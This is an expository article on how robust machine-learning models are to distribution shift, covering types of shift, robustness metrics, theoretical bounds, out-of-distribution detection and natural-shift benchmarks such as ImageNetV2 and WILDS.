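# Robustness of AI systems to distribution shift on familiar tasks

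## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

A machine-learning system learns a task from examples, and its developers usually test it on more examples from the same source. In use, it may receive inputs that differ from those examples, such as images from a different camera, data from another hospital's patients, or a familiar question in new wording. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they call a system robust to the extent that it maintains its performance despite the shift.

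In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a deliberately simple dataset called Waterbirds. They put photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land, and trained a standard image classifier to tell the two apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. On new images with the same mix, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 60.0%, where guessing gets 50%. The overall accuracy barely reflected this weakness, because misclassifying 40% of a group as small as 56 in 4,795 lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. In a city park, where ducks often stand on grass, the classifier would probably make far more errors than the test had suggested.

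A distribution describes how often each input, x, occurs with each correct answer (the label), y, in some setting. The probability of a pair is written P(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which P(x, y) differs between a classifier's training data and the environment where it is used. They argued for a common term, "dataset shift", because they found six others in the literature, including "changing environments" and "fractures between data". "Distribution shift" means the same thing.

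### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the answer. In each standard type of shift, one factor changes while another stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not (a covariate is an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

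Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia predictor built from patients' X-rays in August, when 0.1% of the patients have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but an ill person's lungs look the same as they did in August.

Concept shift changes P(y|x), so the same input can have a different correct answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, where the name for the same drink varies by region across the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. Because the inputs can look the same as before, examining them may not show that the answers are out of date.

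The one-line definitions (P(x) changes, P(y) changes, P(y|x) changes) are handy but a little misleading, because label shift normally changes P(y|x) too. Lipton and colleagues point out that in an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes up, even though the disease produces coughs as before. The types differ in which factor stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie this to cause and effect. They use "covariate shift" where the input determines the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud, and "prior probability shift", an older name for label shift, where the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

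Real changes seldom involve only one type of shift. A hospital that buys a new scanner may also start treating sicker patients and revise its threshold for a diagnosis in the same year. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the cases where both factors change, because they considered them rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common problems, and analyses a broader type that arises when one follows the other. The three-way scheme is still used to classify shifts, for example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models.

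Distribution shift can occur without any change in the world after training, if the training data never resembled the data the system is used on. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students. A classifier could have separated the students' samples from the sick men's almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, and would have been close to useless on real patients.

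### How a fixed classifier can become less reliable

Label shift allows an exact calculation. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. Lipton and colleagues prove in one line that pure label shift leaves both rates alone: the classifier's output depends on the true answer only through the input, so if each answer goes on producing the same inputs, it goes on producing the same outputs. The makeup of the flagged cases changes anyway. Per 1,000 cases:

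| Positives among all cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

Overall accuracy is 90% in every row because the classifier handles 90% of positives and 90% of negatives correctly, regardless of their proportions. A team that tracks accuracy would therefore miss the change, even as people who act on the flags encounter more false alarms. Unflagged cases become safer to ignore, since the share that are truly negative rises from 90% to about 97% when positives fall from 50% to 20%. Whether the classifier has got worse depends on how people use its output. Raschka's *Machine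 Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter that learns from mail that is half spam and then meets mail that is 10% spam. With the rates above, half of the mail such a filter flagged would be legitimate. Because those rates are fixed, the new share of positives can also be inferred from the classifier's output.

### Familiar tasks, harder tasks and attacks

A task is familiar to a system if tasks of that kind were common in its training and it scores well on them under the usual conditions. The second requirement matters because a system can see many examples of a task without getting good at it, and then a low score under new conditions is little evidence that the change in conditions hurt performance.

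A fall in accuracy can also mean that the new items are harder for anyone. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test of image classifiers, and later test sets whose labels people had checked. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a new collection made by repeating the original procedure. People score about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but all 78 standard models in the study scored lower on ImageNetV2, so it is hard to attribute the drop to blurrier pictures or wrong labels. Many robustness tests have no such human comparison, so a drop in accuracy on them could come from either the shift or harder items.

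An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, often by changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker searches for the worst case near a given input, whereas a distribution shift changes which inputs turn up. Taori and colleagues class adversarial examples as synthetic shifts, along with photographs to which software has added noise, blur or fog, and reserve "natural" for test sets of unmodified images. This distinction matters in practice because, in their tests, robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones.

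Some cases have features of both distribution shift and adversarial attack. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs, but it includes only those that one particular network misclassified, so the selection is adversarial. Spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter are attackers, but they also shift the distribution of everyone's mail.

### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is accuracy before the shift minus accuracy after it, in percentage points. The relative drop divides this by accuracy before the shift. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's from 90% to 76%. The absolute drops are 5 and 14 points, and the relative drops are about 6% and 16%. A is more robust by either measure, but B is more accurate both before and after the shift. Someone choosing a model to deploy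 would probably want B, while someone trying to find out which training method protects against shift would want to study A. Both accuracies should therefore be reported alongside either drop.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy on any group in the data, where the groups might be the four combinations of bird and background. The measure is useful because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. The Waterbirds classifier's accuracy will therefore be at least 60.0% however the group proportions shift, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

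That condition can fail. When the same 2025 paper changed the makeup of the minority groups, for instance which species appeared in the rarest kind of Waterbirds image, most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. One method, PDE, had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data and then dropped by about 34.7%. The measure also depends on someone identifying the right groups in advance. If Sagawa and colleagues had not thought of the background as a problem, they would not have measured the low worst-group accuracy.

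Effective robustness deals with the trouble in the comparison of A and B, namely that more accurate models tend to be more accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy after a shift against ordinary accuracy for many standard models and found that the points lay close to a line, a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examined across more datasets and kinds of model. The line gives a prediction β for any level of ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness is what is left over:

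effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

A model on the line scores zero, no matter how far its accuracy drops. The line is straight only on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with ln(a/(1 − a)) and so spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The prediction comes from multiplying the logit of ordinary accuracy by a slope, adding an intercept and converting the result back to an accuracy.

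*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 for average accuracy on a set of natural shifts from ImageNet. An ordinary accuracy of 80% has a logit of about 1.39, so the line predicts 0.76 × 1.39 − 1.49, or about −0.44, which converts back to 39%. For a model with 70% ordinary accuracy, the prediction is 30%. If the 80% model gets 45% after the shift and the 70% model gets 40%, their effective robustness is about 6 and 10 points. The second model has higher effective robustness despite being worse on both tests. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also ask for the relative robustness of any modification meant to make a model robust, which is accuracy after the shift with the modification minus accuracy after the shift without it. This is different from the relative drop. A modification that raises effective robustness by making the model worse at everything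 has negative relative robustness.

When models have very different training data, their measured effective robustness also depends on which ordinary test is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models did when the test set was drawn from YFCC. This happens because a model scores lower on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a low score after the shift and the model beats that prediction. Shi and colleagues instead predict from accuracy on both ordinary tests at once, which turns the line into a plane. On that measure, the apparent advantage of models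 trained on captioned images shrinks considerably. A figure for effective robustness therefore means little unless the reader knows the ordinary test and the baseline models used to fit the line.

### Habitual and deliberate responses

These measures treat a system as a black box, but the question of whether practised responses or step-by-step reasoning cope better with unfamiliar conditions is about how the system produces its responses.

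A habitual response comes from a learned association with the situation, without a new assessment of its consequences. A deliberate response depends on the results of intermediate steps, such as a search through possible moves or a written calculation. A commuter who turns left at a junction because she always does is acting out of habit. If she hears that the road is flooded and works out another route in her head, she is deliberating. A change in an action's consequences can therefore alter a deliberate response immediately, provided the steps take the change into account, while a habit generally changes only after new learning.

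In psychology, Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic System 1 thinking from slow, effortful System 2 thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), an informal guide for engineers, applies these terms to software and classes large language models as "System 2 machines", partly because they produce text one piece at a time. By that criterion, a model reciting a nursery rhyme would count as deliberating, which seems like a good reason not to define the distinction by speed.

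Critics of two-system accounts object more generally that speed, effort and awareness do not always vary together in the way these accounts predict. A strong chess player can see a good move at once and be fully aware of why it is good. A driver can spend forty minutes on a well-known road and remember none of it. If these features do not cluster, there may not be two separate systems. The definition by production is compatible with this objection because it allows one brain or one network to respond in both ways, and even to mix them in a single response, as when a chess program searches several moves ahead and then judges the final positions by learned association. However, it requires evidence about the process, which is much harder to observe than a response time.

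A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In the first stage of training, it goes through an enormous body of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages use example conversations and ratings of the model's answers. In use, the model produces a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Nobody can tabulate the distribution of such large and varied training text, so claims that a task is familiar to a language model usually rest on indirect signs, such as how common the problem is in public writing and how well the model does on the standard version.

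A reasoning model gets further training, typically on problems with checkable answers and with a reward for correct ones, and learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an intermediate result can change what follows. But each step still comes from learned associations, and the model can write out a practised solution line by line for a problem it no longer fits.

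## What theory can and cannot guarantee after a shift

An ordinary accuracy test comes with a statistical guarantee. If a team draws 1,000 cases at random from the setting where it will use a model, and the model gets 962 of them right, its accuracy in that setting is very probably within about 1.2 percentage points of 96.2%. This holds however the model works, as long as the test cases and the later cases come from the same distribution. After a shift, the test score alone no longer guarantees anything about accuracy, because the inputs that have become more common may be the ones the model gets wrong. Any guarantee then requires an extra assumption about how the old and new settings are related.

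### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for tasks with two possible answers. They consider a source setting S, where labelled examples are plentiful, and a target setting T, where labels are scarce or missing. Let H be the class of models that training could return, for instance all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Leaving aside a term for finite samples, every model h in H satisfies

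error in T ≤ error in S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's ordinary error, which a labelled test measures.

The second term, ½ d, compares the inputs of the two settings by how often models in H disagree on them. If two models disagree on 5% of daytime images and 30% of night images, the gap is 25 percentage points, and ½ d is the largest such gap for any pair in H. This measure leaves out differences between the two distributions that no model in H could respond to. Including every difference would make the measure impossible to estimate accurately from a finite sample. A team can also count disagreements on unlabelled inputs.

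The third term, λ, is the combined error (error in S plus error in T) of h*, the model in H for which that sum is lowest. In T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher in T than in S, and in S they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound, since the errors of h* in S and T sum to λ. If a model's source error is 4%, ½ d is 10 points and λ is 3%, its target error is at most 17%.

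Since λ includes an error rate in the target setting, finding it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a team with enough target labels to estimate λ well would not need to bring in a model from elsewhere. Without those labels, a team can miss even an extreme concept shift. Suppose two regions have exactly the same inputs but opposite correct answers. Then d is zero, and a model with no errors in the first region is wrong every time in the second. The bound still holds, because any model that is right about an input in one region is wrong about it in the other, which makes λ 100%. But the team cannot detect the failure from anything it can measure without labels from the second region.

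In their experiments on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible. A classifier that gives praising words a positive weight and critical words a negative one should work for almost any product, so a single model can probably do well on both the source and target products. This is a reasonable judgement about how people write reviews, but they could not have reached it from the unlabelled data alone.

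### Reweighting a test for a new mix of inputs

Under covariate shift, a team can estimate the new accuracy itself. Let P be the distribution of the test inputs, Q the distribution in deployment, and c(x) the chance that the model is right on input x. The correct answers to each input have not changed, so c(x) is the same in both settings, and

accuracy in deployment = Σ Q(x) · c(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · c(x)

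The last expression is an average over the test distribution in which each case counts Q(x)/P(x) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 98% of daytime images and 80% of nighttime images, and that 900 of its 1,000 test images were taken by day. In the planned deployment, half the images will be taken at night. Each day image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

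| Conditions | Test images | Correct | Weight | Correct after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 882 | 0.56 | 490 |
| Night | 100 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 962 | | 890 |

Reweighting lowers the estimate from 96.2% to 89% and requires no new labels. The new estimate is less precise because the 100 night images account for half of it. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of test images by the mean squared weight, which here is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5², or about 2.78. This gives an effective sample size of about 360, and the standard error grows from about 0.6 to about 2 percentage points. If only 10 of the 1,000 test images had been taken at night, the effective sample size would be about 40.

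Now suppose that a tenth of the deployment images show fog, which never occurred in the test. The weight for a foggy image would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no foggy test images to apply it to. If the other nine tenths divide evenly between clear days and clear nights, the model gets 89% of them right, which contributes 80.1 points to the overall accuracy. Fog contributes anything from 0 to 10 points, so the accuracy lies between 80.1% and 90.1%. To narrow that range, someone has to collect foggy images or make an assumption, such as that the model does no worse in fog than in darkness. Importance weighting needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new setting must have had some chance of appearing in the old one.

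### Variables that the weights leave out

The calculation also assumed that the model would be as accurate on night images in deployment as on those in the test. Suppose that 80 of the 100 night images in the test showed lit streets, and that the model got 70 of those right but only 10 of the 20 images of unlit streets. If every street in the deployment area is unlit, night accuracy there is 50% and overall accuracy is 74%. Weighting by day and night alone still gives an estimate of 89%. Weights that also accounted for street lighting would have given the right answer, but only if someone had recorded the lighting.

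Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study this problem for text in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Some relevant variables, such as who wrote the text, are absent from it. Others are there for a human reader, but the model loses them when it converts the text into numbers. The researchers tested the consequences on the language model GPT-4.1, using MATH, a set of competition problems they expected it to have seen in training, and MATH-Perturb, a set of altered versions of those problems. They estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems from its results on MATH, combining importance weights with a second model that predicted GPT-4.1's loss (a measure of its error) from the text.

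The estimates were too optimistic. The gap was smaller when the alterations were superficial, such as new numbers, and larger when they changed the logic of the problem. Part of the reason may be that the estimates did not account for the model's familiarity with a problem, since the wording does not show whether the model was trained on it.

A check on overlap might have missed the trouble. Lin and colleagues measure overlap by the mean squared weight, which is 1 for identical distributions and was 2.78 in the day/night example. For most of the simpler text models they tried, the value between MATH and the harder altered problems was close to 1, which would normally suggest that the two sets are nearly the same, but these models had failed to represent the difference in logic. The representation from GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave a much larger and more accurate value.

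Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the bias. It depends on how much the omitted variables would improve predictions of the loss and how much they would change the weights. The available data alone cannot determine either quantity, so the user has to choose plausible values. This choice also affects training. In one experiment, readers had rated how positive a sentence sounded, and the two settings differed in what the writers had intended. Assuming moderately strong omitted variables during training improved performance in the new setting, but the benefit declined when the assumption became too pessimistic.

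### Equal test scores, different models

The discussion so far has considered a fixed model, but training could have returned many others with the same test score, and they may respond differently to a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

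They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second less than 5%. A fitting procedure returns one or the other depending on its starting values.

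Neural networks have far more parameters that the training data can leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not help identify which copies did better on the pixelated ones, because the correlation between the two was weak and its confidence interval included zero. This is compatible with the finding that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy across models of very different quality, because that relation cannot rank 50 networks that all score about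 75.9%.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the shift. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points under severe changes in brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The ObjectNet figure was about twice that for ordinary images of the same classes. The pixelation result is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one. More training data did not remove the problem. A larger network first trained on about 300 million images reached 86.2% on the ordinary test, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on images with severely altered contrast.

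Underspecification differs from a misleading pattern in the training data. As an example of such a pattern, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks help predict the diagnosis, so the best possible model on the ordinary test would use them, and retraining with another seed would not help. When a training procedure is underspecified, some of the models it could return may perform well after the shift, but an ordinary test cannot identify them. A team could find them by testing several candidates under the conditions it expects, such as on images from a camera absent from training.

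### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Even if nobody can say how a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, it might be able to recognise them and decline to answer. Practical methods for doing this, known as out-of-distribution detection, have some success. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a detector can come with a guarantee. The training examples all belong to known classes, but an unknown share of later inputs belongs to classes that never occurred in training. The system must classify inputs from the known classes and flag the rest. The task counts as learnable if, as training data grow, a single algorithm's performance approaches that of the best model in the set it chooses from, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

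When any combination of familiar and new cases is possible, no algorithm can learn to detect the new ones for any non-trivial class of models. Overlap between the two makes detection difficult, even though overlap helps importance weighting. Suppose the same blurred X-ray could come from pneumonia, which the system was trained to recognize, or from a new disease. Whether the system should flag the image depends on how common the new disease is, and the training data don't show this.

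Fang and colleagues also proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. This result covers many classes of models with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to an easier version of the task, with no restriction on the class of models and no fixed limit on how many examples the algorithm may use. After any finite sample, an input between two training examples could still be familiar or unfamiliar.

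The positive results add conditions that settle such cases:

- Fang and colleagues show that fully connected neural networks can learn the task without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then only if the network is large enough. Digital images technically qualify, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7,398 forms, so a guarantee that relies on this condition has little practical content.
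- If there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded range, the task is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one model comes close to the lowest possible error on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.
- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance apart, Garov and Chaudhuri give an algorithm that learns to separate them. It amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. They can state in advance how many examples this takes only if the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size.

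The distance condition fits some cases much better than others. The theory is encouraging for distinguishing photographs of animals and vehicles from handwritten digits, which differ from them in both content and style. When the unfamiliar inputs are photographs of other kinds of object in the same style, Fang and colleagues warn that overlap may make the task unlearnable, and they leave open whether it is feasible. In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained similar impossibility results for AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

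### Assumptions and the size of the bounds

A team can check some of the assumptions behind these guarantees using unlabelled inputs from the new setting. People can notice fog in the new images that was absent from the test set. The team can also train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, as Ben-David and colleagues did to approximate the distance between settings. If the classifier does no better than chance, that kind of model cannot separate the two sets of inputs. Unlabelled inputs cannot establish that the correct answers have stayed the same, that one model could do well in both settings or that no unrecorded variable has changed. Checking those assumptions requires labels or knowledge of how the data arise.

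Even when the assumptions hold, the numbers can be useless as guarantees. The full bound of Ben-David and colleagues includes a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from finite samples:

4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here v is the VC dimension of H, m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The review classifiers used 1,600 words and word pairs, which gives a VC dimension of 1,601, and each type of product had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With δ at 5%, the term comes to between 9 and 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take more than 400 million reviews of each type.

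Ben-David and colleagues left this term out when they compared the theory with their experiments. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and applied to clothing reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. The bound is so loose partly because it has to cover every model in H, including ones that a shift would hurt far more than the model in use. The bound was more useful for comparisons, since classifiers trained on product types at a greater estimated distance from clothing had higher error on clothing reviews.

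Labels from the new setting are much more useful by comparison. For values close to those in the review data, in theory, training on target examples alone is better once about 3,130 are available, however many source examples there are. Measuring accuracy takes fewer labels. If a model is right 89% of the time in its new setting, 400 labelled cases drawn at random from that setting will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points, without any assumption about the old setting. The estimate remains valid as long as conditions don't change after the team draws the cases.

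## Benchmarks built from shifts that occurred naturally

The theoretical bounds are mostly too loose to predict how much accuracy a model will lose in a new setting, so researchers have measured the losses directly. They train models on data from one setting and test them on labelled data from another, such as a later year, a different region or a new hospital. They choose which data to compare, but the differences arise naturally.

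### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 to check whether the classifiers would score as well on new images. They collected photographs that had been uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to select images that matched their class labels, using the original instructions. The resulting test set has 10,000 images. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes.

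On the new images, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet models and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10 models. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When a model only had to include the right label among its top five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, came 64th on both the original and new tests.

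Chance cannot explain drops this large, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. Researchers may have overfitted their models to the original test set by spending years keeping whatever changes raised the score on those particular images. Alternatively, the new images may differ from the old ones despite careful copying of the original collection method.

Recht and colleagues favour the second explanation. If overfitting had caused the drops, newer models should have lost more accuracy, because they had more opportunity to overfit, but they generally lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The researchers could also restore the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. This is good evidence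 but not quite decisive, since newer models could have overfitted more and still lost less if they were also better at handling new images.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet on both the old and new CIFAR-10 tests, without any CIFAR-10 training. These models had no chance to fit the peculiarities of CIFAR-10's training images. They still did worse on the new test, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the CIFAR-10 drop therefore seems to come from training on the old data, and part from new images that are harder for current models. As with ImageNetV2, people do about equally well on the old and new tests.

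### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, whereas Recht and colleagues had tried to avoid any shift. In FMoW-WILDS, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The score is worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. In Camelyon17-WILDS, models decide whether small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients contain tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

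The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) cites WILDS as evidence that accuracy is consistently and substantially lower after a real shift. On Camelyon17, however, no single figure describes the gap well. Miller and colleagues trained many models on it, and those that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to about 95% at the new one. Such a spread is what one would expect from underspecification, and it remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs.

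A major strength of WILDS is that nobody had to guess what a realistic shift looks like. However, real shifts usually involve several changes at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. In FMoW-WILDS, for example, both the years and the mix of regions change. Miller and colleagues think that staining and imaging account for most of the shift in Camelyon17. Strong data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of the images) considerably reduced the spread at the new hospital, which fits their view, but some of the spread remained. A hospital that saw a model's accuracy fall from 95% to 70% would likewise know that the model was failing, but not whether to standardise its staining, replace its scanner or collect data on its own patients.

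### Accuracy on the line

Camelyon17 is unusual in that ordinary accuracy poorly predicts how a model will do on it. On many other shifts, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after the shift very well, because models lie close to a line like the one used to measure effective robustness. To find out how general this pattern is, Miller and colleagues trained models on data from one setting, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the amount of data and the length of training, and tested each model in both settings.

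Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models. Before fitting a straight line, they converted both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which serves the same purpose as the logit scale. For a given accuracy, it returns how many standard deviations above the mean a point on a bell curve must be to have that share of the area below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in converted accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

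| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, after earlier training on ImageNet | New wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS only | New wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, even old methods like nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but rarely off it. For such a shift, the model with the higher ordinary accuracy is therefore usually the better choice, although any model will probably score lower than it does on ordinary tests.

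The bounds from theory don't predict this. They limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, but here the accuracies are often far apart, and one still determines the other almost exactly. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. In their model, the inputs in two classes form round clouds of points with centres μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier predicts an input's class from which side of a boundary it falls on. If w is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(w·μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

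Now let the shift multiply the centres by α, push them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The new accuracy is

Φ[(α w·μ + β w·Δ) / (γσ)]

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed w, so w·Δ is close to zero. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

which is a straight line with slope α/γ, whichever linear classifier is used. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ordinary accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5% and one of 80% becomes about 72%.

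The argument also suggests when the line should fail. It requires Δ to be unrelated to w, but an attacker who knows the model can choose the worst Δ for it, and a model already trained on data resembling the new setting may have learned a w that suits Δ. It also assumes that the clouds stay round, but real image data vary more in some directions than in others, and noise that is equally strong in every direction changes the shape of their cloud. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images.

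### Where the relation reverses

Even when models with higher accuracy on ordinary data also have higher average accuracy on shifted data, they can do worse on some groups of shifted cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test items each model got right. They then used an algorithm to look for a set of items on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and checked the result on other models in case the pattern was peculiar to those used in the search.

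The largest set with a clearly negative correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy came from chest X-rays. Models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on 55,000 of them (77%). For the overall correlation to be positive, the models with higher ordinary accuracy must have outperformed the others on the remaining 23% by more than they fell behind on the 77%. In PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest such set had only 250 of 3,929 items.

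These sets differ from a selection of the hardest items. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the items that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, and when they chose items at random, it was strongly positive. They attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, which are patterns that improve predictions on ordinary data but cause errors after the shift, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. In the wildlife camera data, for example, the reversed set included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the other images were more like the daylight photographs from training.

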